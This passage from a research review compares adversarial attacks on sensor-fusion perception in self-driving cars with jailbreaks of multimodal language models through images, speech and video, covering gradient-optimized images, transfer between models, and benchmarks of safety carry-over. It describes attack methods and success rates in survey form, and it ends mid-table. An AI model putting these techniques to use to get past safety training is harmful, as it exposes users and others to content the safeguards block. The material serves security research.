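After finding that fusion stopped a careless attacker, Hallyburton and colleagues asked what a more careful one could do by attacking only the LiDAR. Their method relies on the fact that a camera image doesn't record distance, so a car in the image could be small and nearby or large and further away. The car's possible positions form a pyramid with its tip at the camera and the car's outline as its cross-section. A pyramid with its tip cut off is called a frustum, so the team named its method the frustum attack.

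The attacker places false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of a real car or behind it. The camera still shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree. The fusion software may then report a car at the false distance, miss the real one, or do both, in which case the car seems to have moved. In one example, 20 false points behind a car outweighed 238 genuine points on it. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't have to tamper with the camera or know which algorithm the victim uses.

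The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven algorithms, four of which used sensor fusion, with a public driving dataset. They could create a false object for nearly every car between 15 and 40 meters away with every algorithm. Hiding the real car was harder, but at 35 meters it worked on about half of the cars with every algorithm except EPNET.

Those figures count a car as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of false points worked, and the team tried a great many combinations. They show that almost every scene had a weak spot, but an attacker might not find it on the first attempt. Jailbreak success rates are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they also count the best of many attempts. Attacks generally worked better on distant cars, which have fewer genuine points.

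A single false detection rarely matters, because a car tracks objects over time and drops those that appear only briefly, so the team also tested sequences of false detections. In a simulated intersection, they injected ten clusters of points over two seconds, and the tracking software accepted eight of them as a car accelerating toward the victim, with a collision about one second away. They then fed altered sensor data to Apollo, the eighth system in the study, which responded with an unnecessary emergency stop. A simulator replayed the resulting driving commands, so the deception and the braking did not happen in one continuous run.

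With real hardware, the team could place false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but both the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. The attack would be dangerous mainly to a moving car, and the equipment needed to aim at one did not yet fully exist.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that their removal attack, which erases an obstacle from the LiDAR data, cut the detection rate of three fusion models by between 43 and 76 percent, even though the camera still recorded the obstacle clearly. The camera probably accounted for the remaining detections, so fusion did reduce the harm, but not enough to protect pedestrians reliably.

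### Attacks through the camera, and through both sensors

A camera is cheaper to attack than a LiDAR because an attacker can print a pattern on paper. But the camera seems a less promising target, because LiDAR usually contributes more to three-dimensional detection. Accurate LiDAR data should therefore be able to outweigh a misleading image.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six models that combine camera and LiDAR data, most of which merge features from the two sensors early. They used full knowledge of each model to compute printable patterns, called patches, and left the LiDAR data untouched. Attaching a patch to an object lowered the average confidence score for that object from 0.728 to 0.156, but the models detected everything else about as well as before.

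The LiDAR helped a little. A camera-only model lost 90 percent of its confidence in the target, while the fusion models lost between 69 and 89 percent. This is a small benefit from an expensive sensor, at least against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

A patch on the road, meant to hide any nearby object, worked on only two of the six fusion models. Their scores on a standard measure of detection accuracy, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four fusion models and the camera-only model barely changed. In the two vulnerable models, a pattern in one part of the image could disrupt detection elsewhere, despite the added LiDAR. The contrast between the models suggests that how a model combines its inputs can matter more than how many it has.

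The physical evidence is limited. The team photographed pedestrians on a closed road, with and without a patch, and replaced the front camera images in 30 frames of an existing dataset with these photographs. The LiDAR data came from the original scene, with people in similar positions. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, but no vehicle recorded both sensors' data during an attack.

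In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors by simulating a single object with a specially designed shape and texture on the roof of a car. A cascaded model and a model that learned from the two sensors together each failed to detect the car more than half the time. The camera data contributed more to the attack's success than the lidar data for both models, which fits what Cheng and colleagues later found.

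Cao, Wang and colleagues attacked the camera and LiDAR together by changing only an object's shape. Shape determines both which pixels an object covers and where laser pulses hit it, so one distortion affects both sensors consistently and the attacker has nothing to synchronize. The team designed objects such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. In simulations based on 100 real driving scenes per object type, the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, another open driving system, failed to detect the objects more than 91 percent of the time. An object designed for one fusion algorithm also evaded another about 75 percent of the time.

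They then 3D-printed the objects. A LiDAR on a real vehicle missed one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both sensors, the object escaped detection at 85 to 90 percent of the 20 positions tested. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

This attack contradicts the assumption behind fusion more directly than any of the others. A single cone deceived both sensors, which engineers had assumed would take two carefully coordinated attacks. Both sensors measure the same object, so their errors are not independent. However, the team needed full knowledge of the fusion software, and the collisions were simulated.

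### How often did anyone test fusion, or a whole car?

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 41 examined attacks on the input to a sensor, seven examined attacks on the processing of its data, and six examined attacks on the fusion step. Some studies belong to more than one group. Only 15 included tests in the real world, and fewer still covered a range of weather and lighting.

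Sixteen of the studies proposed fusion as a defense, but Khan and colleagues found that they often gave no evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. For example, a team would show that it could deceive a camera and then suggest adding a LiDAR. The reviewers attribute this partly to a belief that redundancy is secure in itself and partly to cost, because testing fusion requires expensive equipment and expertise in several fields.

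The reviewers' own experiment has a similar limitation. To imitate an attacker who projects infrared light and spoofs the LiDAR at the same time, they inserted a pedestrian into camera images and matching points into LiDAR data. This tests whether fusion software would accept false data that agree across both sensors. The reviewers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether anyone could produce such data on a road, where sunlight and the camera's infrared filter would interfere.

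In a 2025 *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers to ask whether deceiving a sensor changes what the vehicle does. They traced how an error passes through detection, tracking, prediction and planning until the vehicle brakes, swerves or crashes, and noted where the error might stop. Their review covers drones and ground robots as well as cars. It excludes vehicles driven by a single large model, including any in which a language model might follow text on a sign as an instruction.

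Many perception errors never affect how the vehicle drives. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attacker who wants to hide an obstacle has to succeed frame after frame. A phantom car has to appear close to trigger hard braking, but nearby objects normally produce dense LiDAR points, which are difficult to fake. Apollo doesn't predict the path of an object that is barely moving, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out might work on a research model but have no effect on Apollo.

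Prediction software can make other errors worse. A phantom at medium range may be too far away to cause braking, but if it seems to move toward the vehicle's path, the software can predict an imminent collision. Fusion can also add failures, because it depends on sensor data from the same moment. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a car 10 meters ahead.

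The two reviews emphasize different aspects of sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues describe it as a neglected target that attackers can use against the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues call it a significant obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, since an object missing from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera. But they found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with fusion.

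In experiments, sensor fusion stops many attacks that don't account for it, so success rates measured on a single sensor probably overstate the danger to a car with several. Fusion has done much worse against attacks designed with it in mind, so adding sensors is not a sufficient defense. For most published attacks, nobody has tested whether fusion would stop them.

Fusion offers some protection, but only if the attacker cannot control every sensor. A jailbreaker controls all of a model's inputs, so he can make the text, the picture and the recording agree. A third party who plants an instruction in a picture is more like the LiDAR spoofer, because both control one input and have to guess the others. However, the frustum attack needed only a rough idea of what the camera would show. Similarly, a third party may only need to guess what a user is likely to ask about a web page.

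## How much control does each channel give an attacker?

Researchers can compare channels by bandwidth, the number of bits an attacker can set through each one. An image gives an attacker thousands of times more bandwidth than a line of text, which helps explain why altered images are so effective against a model the attacker has a copy of. Bandwidth explains much less about attacks on commercial models, whose internals the attacker can't see.

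A bit is a choice between two options, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log2 V bits. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) compares a text attack of 20 tokens with a color image of 512 by 512 pixels. With a vocabulary of 160,000, the tokens carry about 350 bits. The image carries about 6.3 million bits, because each pixel has three color values of 8 bits each. That figure is only an upper limit, because the encoder condenses the image and much of the information never reaches the language model.

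### Why images are easier to search

Bandwidth measures how many inputs an attacker could choose from, but he still has to find one that works. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel at once whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the desired reply more likely. He adjusts all the pixels a little, recalculates and repeats. With text, he has to swap whole tokens and check which swaps help, because a token such as "cat" has no other token a small step away in the direction the gradient points.

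In a 2023 study of aligned models, Carlini and colleagues tested whether two of the best text attacks then available could make models produce a chosen toxic phrase, giving each attack 30 tokens. Against Vicuna, an aligned model, the better attack succeeded 6 percent of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 8 percent when they came after. Against GPT-2, an older model without alignment training, it succeeded 67 and 84 percent of the time.

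To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built test problems that were certain to have a solution. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then asked the attacks to find any string with the same effect. The better attack solved 11 percent of the problems, and 31 percent when given ten times as many tokens. The attacks were missing solutions that existed, and the extra tokens made up for only a small part of the search's weakness.

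Altered images, by contrast, succeeded every time on the open multimodal models the team attacked. One of these, Mini GPT-4, used Vicuna as its language model without retraining it, so image attacks worked on a language model that had mostly resisted text attacks. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained the chosen word, so the figures measure control over wording, not whether the model gave useful help with anything harmful.

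Carlini and colleagues predicted that a better text attack would also work on aligned models, and one called GCG appeared the same year. It uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps. As Schaeffer and colleagues recount, it produced strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although later researchers disputed how widely such strings work. GCG improved the search without widening the text channel.

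*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar et al., 2024) compared GCG with image attacks on one model, Chameleon-7B. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 discrete tokens. This step has no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation while searching for attacks. With the approximation in place, image attacks worked on 57 of 80 harmful requests, while 20-token text attacks worked on 51. The image attack also needed little more than a third of the computation.

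That is a modest gain for fifty times as many tokens, and it depended on the approximation. With the model's real tokenizer restored, the more durable of the two kinds of image worked on 38 requests, fewer than the text attack, and the other kind worked on none. The paper's ranking of images as the stronger attack would therefore not hold for an attacker who has to submit the image to an unmodified copy of the model.

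### Fort's formula

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed that an attacker's control over a model's output depends on how many bits of the input the attacker controls. Fort tested this on text-only models by editing their activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each position in its input. He edited only the first list, the embedding.

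The goal was strict. Fort picked a random sequence of tokens and searched for an edit that made the model produce exactly that sequence. He then recorded the length at which half of the attempts succeeded. This length grew in proportion to the number of positions he edited, and his formula for the number of output tokens controlled per edited position is

κ = dp / (χ log2 V).

Here κ (kappa) is the number of output tokens, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent one position, p is how many bits are used to store each number, and V is the vocabulary size. The attacker therefore sets dp bits at one position, and specifying one output token takes log2 V bits. χ (chi), which Fort calls attack resistance, is the number of input bits an attacker has to control to fix one bit of output. If every input bit were fully effective, χ would be 1.

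Fort's example has d = 512 and p = 16, so one position holds 8,192 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. With χ = 1, one position could dictate about 525 tokens, and with χ near 22 it dictates about 24. (The paper's text prints 2,048 bits where the formula gives 8,192. The smaller figure would be right if each number had 16 possible values, but each has 16 bits.)

Fort measured about 24 tokens on a model of this size, but he calculated χ from that measurement, so the match is not evidence for the formula. The formula can predict something new only if χ is about the same in other models.

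| Model | Parameters | d | Output tokens per position (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
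| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |

The Pythia models, which share a design and training data, roughly fit Fort's summary of χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, but the other three models all lie above that range. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia make the clearest comparison because they have the same d and p and almost the same vocabulary. A constant χ would give them nearly the same κ, but the measured values are 43, 78 and 128. All eight models are also tiny by current standards.

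The formula was more accurate within a single model. Fort tried letting the attacker change only a fraction of the numbers at a position, and requiring one edit to work on up to eight different texts at once. In both cases control fell about in proportion, as the theory predicts. The distance between the edit and the output mattered surprisingly little. In the smallest Pythia model, an edit lost no strength with up to 100 unrelated tokens in between, and after 2,000 it still controlled about eight tokens.

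Fort also attacked the same small model through ordinary text. Forcing one output token took about eight input tokens, so a position under text attack gave about 200 times less control than one whose activations were edited. The formula had predicted a factor of about 500, so each bit of text controlled 2.6 times as much as a bit of activation. Fort attributes this to the model being trained on tokens and never on arbitrary lists of numbers. The true ratio may be higher than 2.6, because his text search fixed one token at a time without going back, and the puzzles of Carlini and colleagues had shown how much a weak search can miss.

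### Newer models gave more control per bit

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar experiment to find out how far text can be compressed, rather than to attack a model. For each text, they searched for one embedding that would make an unmodified language model reproduce the text with at least 99 percent of the tokens correct. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single embedding.

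The two studies partly agree where they overlap. In Fort's test of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, one position controlled 128 random tokens, compared with 139 tokens of random words in the later study. For the 160-million-parameter version, the figures are 36 and 65. Some difference is expected because whole words are slightly easier for a model to predict than tokens drawn at random.

The newer results count against a constant χ. Among models with around a billion parameters, capacity ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and newer models used more of the same theoretical capacity. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that differences in training quality explain this. If so, a better-trained model may give more control to whoever sets its embeddings, and measurements on models from 2023 would understate what is possible now. Even the newer models stayed below the theoretical limit, which is 1,931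 tokens of Llama's vocabulary for an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Llama-3.2-1B reached 512.

Kuratov and colleagues also found that the limit on what an embedding can make a given model output is a roughly fixed amount of surprise, rather than a fixed length. Surprise here means the number of bits by which the text departs from the model's own predictions. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. An attacker can therefore dictate more text when that text is more predictable to the model.

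### A real image has to pass through an encoder

Fort and Kuratov both set each number in the embeddings directly. An attacker who uploads a picture chooses only the pixels, which the encoder and the projection model turn into embeddings, so he can reach only the embeddings that some picture produces. Fort named multimodal models as a main reason to take his results seriously, since they insert image data as activations, but he didn't test one.

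The encoder evidently leaves enough control for an attacker with a copy of the model, since Carlini and colleagues succeeded every time. But Fort's formula has no term for the encoder, so we can't tell from d and p alone how much control survives it. The conversion can matter a lot, as it did with Chameleon's tokenizer, which wiped out one kind of attack image and weakened the other. Neither Fort nor Kuratov tested audio, and neighboring frames of sound are far from independent, so a speech encoder's rapid stream of embeddings may give an attacker much less bandwidth than its rate suggests.

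### Optimized images rarely work on other models

Attackers can't calculate gradients for a closed commercial model because they don't have its parameters. They can instead optimize an image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. If it does, researchers say the attack transfers. GCG's text strings had transferred this way, and so had the altered images that fool image classifiers.

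Schaeffer and colleagues expected the same of jailbreak images and tested more than 40 open vision-language models. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimizing an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing it against one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no others.

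Attack images transferred only between near-identical models. Another model scored how harmful and helpful the replies were. Among models that had started from the same parameters and trained on overlapping data, an image made for one raised the others' scores from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model attacked. Extra training weakened the effect, and an image made for a model after one pass through its training data did little to the same model after three passes. An image made for eight close relatives of a target at once usually worked on the target, with scores near the maximum. None of these attacks worked on one related model, which differed only in that its developers had first trained the connection between encoder and language model separately.

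Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the same bandwidth that makes an image attack easy to optimize also keeps it from working on other models. With millions of bits to adjust, the search can exploit peculiarities of the models it is run against, without having to find weaknesses that other models share. A text attack has far fewer options, so one that works is more likely to work on other models too.

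Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation, which concerns where the attack acts. Suppose a model computes its output as w · φ(x), where x is the input, φ(x) is the model's internal representation of it and w is a list of weights. A second model gives exactly the same outputs but stores its representations rotated by Q. Any change to x affects both models equally. A change δ made directly to the representation adds w · δ to the first model's output and w · (Qδ) to the second's. If δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first model and the rotation is random, the effect on the second is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder him, and its average size relative to the first is about

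√(2 / (πH)),

where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. For H = 4,096, that is a little over 1 percent.

All language models share text as an input, but Gupta and colleagues argue that an image, once it has passed through the encoder and projection, acts more like a direct change to one model's representation. Their argument also makes Fort's activation edits look like a reasonable stand-in for an image, at least in models with a separate encoder.

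Their experiments mostly fit this account. Text strings optimized on two vision-language models succeeded up to 100 percent of the time on some of 14 other models but failed completely on others. Optimized embeddings did not transfer between independently developed language models, but did between versions of one Llama model that the team had trained further on different data. Those versions represented the same text almost identically, with an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while independent models scored below 0.05. Attacks also transferred between vision-language models when the team applied them to the image representation after the projection step, bypassing the encoder and projection. This suggests that the projection is the part that differs most between models. The paper acknowledges that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the mathematics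 illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it for them.

Attacks do transfer between closely related models, such as a public model and a product made by lightly retraining it. Anyone can download the public model and practice attacks on it, so companies that build on open models have little reason to be reassured by the cases where transfer failed.

### Later attacks that transferred better

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) reports a single image that works across many requests and on models it was not made for. The claim that it works across many requests is well supported. In the best version of the attack, an image optimized for one model drew unsafe replies to between 65 and 93 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model.

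There is much less evidence for transfer. The team optimized images on three of four models and tested each image on the remaining model.

| Model left out | Unsafe replies, no attack | Unsafe replies, transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9% | 2.1–2.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2 | 3.4% | 2.1–2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 31.4–32.2% |

Only LLaVA, which had the weakest safety training, changed much. A simple text trick, starting the model's reply with a phrase of agreement, got LLaVA to 45.3 percent. On balance, these results support Schaeffer and colleagues.

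A stronger challenge came from Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They acted on the suggestion that images have too much freedom by restricting theirs to smooth patterns that had to keep working when moved, turned or resized. They also rewarded replies with the right meaning, whereas earlier attacks had required exact words. They made each image using one open model and tested it on four others with two sets of harmful requests.

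| Attack | First set, model attacked | First set, other models | Second set, model attacked | Second set, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 16% | 41% | 10% | 25% |
| With an unrestricted image | 90% | 52% | 63% | 30% |
| With a restricted image | 82% | 72% | 73% | 58% |

The unrestricted image added only 4 to 11 points on the other models, while the restricted one added 31 or 32. This is good evidence for the conjecture about excess freedom, because the attack transferred better when the attacker had less control over the image. The result may also fit the explanation from Gupta and colleagues. Under the restrictions, the noise turned into shapes resembling letters, which Cui and colleagues argue many models have learned to recognize. A pattern that several encoders represent similarly is closer to data the models share than to a change specific to one model.

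The gain was smaller on commercial models. The attack succeeded on an average of 32 percent of requests, compared with 20 percent for the plain requests alone. The three targets were small, inexpensive models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), and the team left out the most harmful requests. For these models, the team reported no test of the reworded requests without the image, so part of the 12-point difference may come from the rewording. The attack can transfer to commercial models, but these results don't show that image bandwidth makes transfer easy.

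### A jailbreak may need very few bits

Fort's formula applies to dictating exact words, which few attackers need to do. A jailbreaker's target model can already write the answer, so the attacker only has to keep it from refusing. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun a harmful reply, it continued without further control. In Kuratov and colleagues' terms, the rest of the answer contains little surprise, so the attacker needs almost no control to produce it.

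If the decision to comply takes only a few bits, text already has enough bandwidth to control it, and millions more bits make the search for an attack easier rather than giving the attacker a new power. Cui and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. Across five models that the optimized image had not been made for, pictures of readable text, which carry a few hundred bits of wording, succeeded on 66.5 percent of requests. The optimized image succeeded on 71 percent, and sending the requests with no attack succeeded on 41 percent. The readable pictures did better than the optimized image on two of the five models. However, each request needed its own readable picture, while one optimized image could be reused for all of them.

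Attacks on sensors have also succeeded with a small amount of the right information. Hidden voice commands were only a few words long, and the frustum attack could work with a handful of false laser points.

Bandwidth therefore roughly indicates how easily someone with a copy of a model can find an attack, but not which channel of a closed model is most dangerous. A developer who narrows a channel, for example by shrinking or compressing every uploaded picture, might destroy some finely tuned noise, although Cui and colleagues' patterns were built to survive changes in size. Narrowing the channel would not stop a written instruction that the model could still read.

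## Does safety training on text carry over to images, sound and video?

Safety training on text only partly carries over to other modalities. Most models tested so far refuse openly harmful requests about as often when they are spoken as when they are typed. How well the training carries over to images varies so much between models that an average is of little use. Models seem weaker on video than on still images, but hardly anyone has put the same request to a model both as text and as video.

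These comparisons are easy to get wrong because a model that couldn't read the picture or make out the words may give a harmless answer, which is easily miscounted as a refusal. The model might have complied if it had understood the request. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) call such answers "safe by accident" in *RedVox*. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight speech models they tested, but 9.9 percent of its answers were safe only by accident.

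### Images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *MMJailBench*. They gave 16 models 272 harmful requests in six wordings each, with the instruction either typed or displayed as writing in an image. Both versions included a picture related to the request. Across 261,120 responses, typed instructions succeeded 50.7 percent of the time and displayed ones 40.6 percent. Models misunderstood 4.1 percent of the displayed instructions and 0.4 percent of the typed ones, but this explains little of the gap, since excluding those cases raised the success rate for displayed instructions only to 42.3 percent.

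Switching between typed and displayed instructions changed the success rate by 0.8 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 34 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 50.5 points on the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Wording usually mattered more than whether the instruction was typed or displayed, and the most and least successful wordings differed by more than 40 points. Overall success ranged from 2.2 percent on GPT-5 to 78.4 percent on GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 also graded every response, including its own, so its score warrants some caution.

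Without a picture, requests succeeded 34.8 percent of the time. A blank image, visual noise or a nature scene raised that by at most 2.2 percentage points, while a related picture raised it by 8 to 13. The increase was largest when the picture seemed to show that someone had authorized the request. So the models were responding to what the picture meant. The study did not compare these pictures with typed descriptions of the same documents, so it doesn't show that a picture is more convincing than words.

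Safety training on text carries over most easily to displayed writing, because a model that can read the words may treat them like typed ones. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested pictures that require a model to infer the request. They compared four kinds of image attack with text versions on six models, generally counting a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. The table averages their results over the models that received both versions. The two substitution attacks share one text version.

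| Attack | Text version | Image version | Models on which the image did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 49% | 56% | 4 of 6 |
| Object substitution | 29% | 32% | 3 of 6 |
| Word substitution | 29% | 36% | 4 of 6 |
| Riddle | 49% | 29% | 0 of 5 |

The image version succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 pairings and the text version in 12. The paper emphasizes the cipher attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded on 40.9 percent of requests as an image and 10.7 percent as text. The same attack showed almost no gap on Gemini 3.1 Pro (14.5 percent as an image and 15.1 percent as text). On that model, the substitution attacks succeeded more often as images, at 46 and 49 percent, than as text, at 19 percent.

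Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically generalize to images. Their results support this, but not the broader claim that most models are more vulnerable through images than through text. The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* on the conference website slightly overstates the contrast between text and images. It describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as refusing the text cipher 89 percent of the time, but that figure includes requests that the model misunderstood or only partly answered.

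Misunderstanding matters most for the riddles, which models misread more often when shown as pictures than as text. Azulay and colleagues warn that some of their attacks may have failed because the models were poor at visual reasoning. If so, better models could be easier to attack. Their grading was fairly careful. Three models judged each answer, all three agreed in 84.3 percent of 3,975 evaluations, and ties went to the less harmful reading. But two of the judges were also among the models under attack.

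### Speech

Refusals of openly harmful requests carry over well from text to speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants on the same items in English and Chinese, using both text and speech for every model except GPT-4o-Audio, which took only speech. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91 percent of harmful requests, and speech did not substantially lower the rate. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1 percent) than in English text (82.5 percent). Jailbreaks reduced refusals more in text than in speech.

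Chen and colleagues found much the same on five models. They scored answers to 100 harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how specific and convincing the harmful content was. Answers to plain typed requests averaged 0.04, and answers to plain spoken ones averaged 0.05. The excerpted results in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also show only small differences between speech and text. Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text.

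Other protections carry over less well. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests to repeat, reformat or save credentials such as account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro, the only model with good protection in text, disclosed them in 23.9 percent of typed cases but in 81.2 percent of spoken cases with varied voices and background sounds. The open models disclosed them in 67 to 82 percent of typed cases and slightly less often in speech.

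Gemini 3 Flash recognized 98.0 percent of spoken English credentials as sensitive when asked but still disclosed 88.8 percent of them, so a failure to understand the speech doesn't explain such leaks.

Savoldi and colleagues got less reassuring results with real voices. They tested eight models in five languages on 3,414 entries, with recordings from 26 people. Most of the open models gave harmful or borderline answers more often when a sound accompanied a typed request, and more often still when the harmful content was spoken. Spoken requests drew such answers 10 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. The comparison between speech and text is weaker because the spoken and typed requests were not worded identically. The typed requests with and without sound were identical, however, and on the open model Voxtral, adding a recording of silence or noise raised the share of harmful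 or borderline answers by up to 20 points. In *MMJailBench*, a blank picture added only about two points.

The choice of requests probably explains part of the disagreement. Savoldi and colleagues included stereotypes and other content that an ordinary user might say without meaning harm, and models are less consistent about these than about openly dangerous requests. Most earlier tests also used synthetic voices to read text prompts aloud. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), which uses 588 matched pairs of harmful and harmless recordings made this way, notes that a model may recover something close to a transcript, so its refusals may depend on the words alone. Such tests therefore provide little evidence about risks that come from the sound.

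*VoxSafeBench* tests those risks too. If a child asks how to use a power drill, the words are harmless and only the voice shows that step-by-step instructions would be a bad idea. GPT-4o-Audio answered every such request as if an adult had asked. The best speech model took the child's voice into account 49.3 percent of the time. When the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models responded appropriately in 92.5 percent of cases. Speech models could often identify a child's voice when asked directly, but they often did not apply what they had learned about how to respond to children.

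### Video

There is much less evidence on video. Only four of the 65 attack studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate specifically target it. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 1,460 harmful requests, each with a related eight-second video made of four clips. Averaged over the models, requests succeeded 65 percent of the time when typed alongside the video and 70 percent when displayed inside it. Displaying the request worked better on seven of the eight models. The exception, LLaVA-Video-7B, may simply be bad at reading text in videos.

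In this comparison, moving the request into the video didn't generally protect the model. The comparison doesn't measure how much risk the video added, because both versions included the video, the displayed request had different wording, and the team did not test typed requests alone.

The comparison of video with still images is more direct, because Kang and colleagues also gave four of the models frames from the same videos as separate images. The table shows average success rates.

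| Model | Separate frames | Video of the written request alone | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59% | 72% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33% | 41% | 50% |

The full video worked better than the separate frames on every model, by 14 to 26 points. Kang and colleagues also conclude that moving scenes are more dangerous than a static video, but the difference is clear on only two of the four models. On the other two, a video showing only the written request worked almost as well. How a model handles video input seems to matter at least as much as what happens in the scene.

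The success rate generally rose with the number of different clips, though on some models by only a percentage point or two. Repeating one clip didn't have this effect, and on Qwen3-VL-8B it lowered the rate from 72 percent for a single showing to 55 percent. The researchers' emphasis on varied content doesn't fully explain that drop. The models' internal representations of harmful and harmless videos were distinguishable, but as the number of clips rose, the representations of harmful videos moved closer to those of harmless ones.

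The models could sometimes recognize the harm. When the team asked each model to judge a single frame before processing the video, the average attack success rate fell from 67 to 17 percent. In these models, safety training on still images evidently didn't carry over fully to video, even though a video is a series of images.

*SceneJail* (2026) adds some evidence that context matters. Its attacks, which place requests in a video scenario, outperformed five earlier attacks on all eight models tested. But this comparison doesn't show how the same requests would do as text.

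### The Alignment Curse

Most of these results concern refusals that fail to carry over, but Chen and colleagues describe how jailbreaks can carry over. If a model represents speech and text in nearly the same way, a jailbreak that works in text should also work when read aloud. They call this the alignment curse, where "alignment" means the similarity of the model's representations of two modalities, not its training to follow rules.

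They measure the difference between the representations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. Let P_speech and P_text be the distributions of a model's internal representations when it receives the same set of requests as speech and as text. If

KL(P_speech ‖ P_text) ≤ δ,

then

|p_speech − p_text| ≤ √(δ/2),

where p_speech and p_text are the probabilities of an unsafe output.

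The proof starts with the probability that the rest of the model produces an unsafe output from a given internal representation. This probability is between 0 and 1, so its average can't differ between two distributions of representations by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality then limits that distance to √(δ/2). The proof assumes that the rest of the model processes both kinds of representation identically.

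Suppose a set of jailbreaks produces unsafe output with probability 0.80 in text, and δ is 0.02. The probability in speech can differ from this by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, so it is at least 0.70. At δ = 2, the maximum difference is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information when δ is 2 or more.

A small divergence δ is sufficient for jailbreaks to carry over, but not necessary, because a model with a large δ might still respond to both versions in the same way. In a cascade, if the recognizer transcribes the speech perfectly, the language model receives the same input for both versions and δ is zero.

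Chen and colleagues estimated δ on two models for spoken versions of three published text attacks. The bound also applies to the average of a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, so it can be compared with their measurements.

| Model | Attack | Estimated δ | Score in text | Lowest speech score under the bound | Measured speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
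| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
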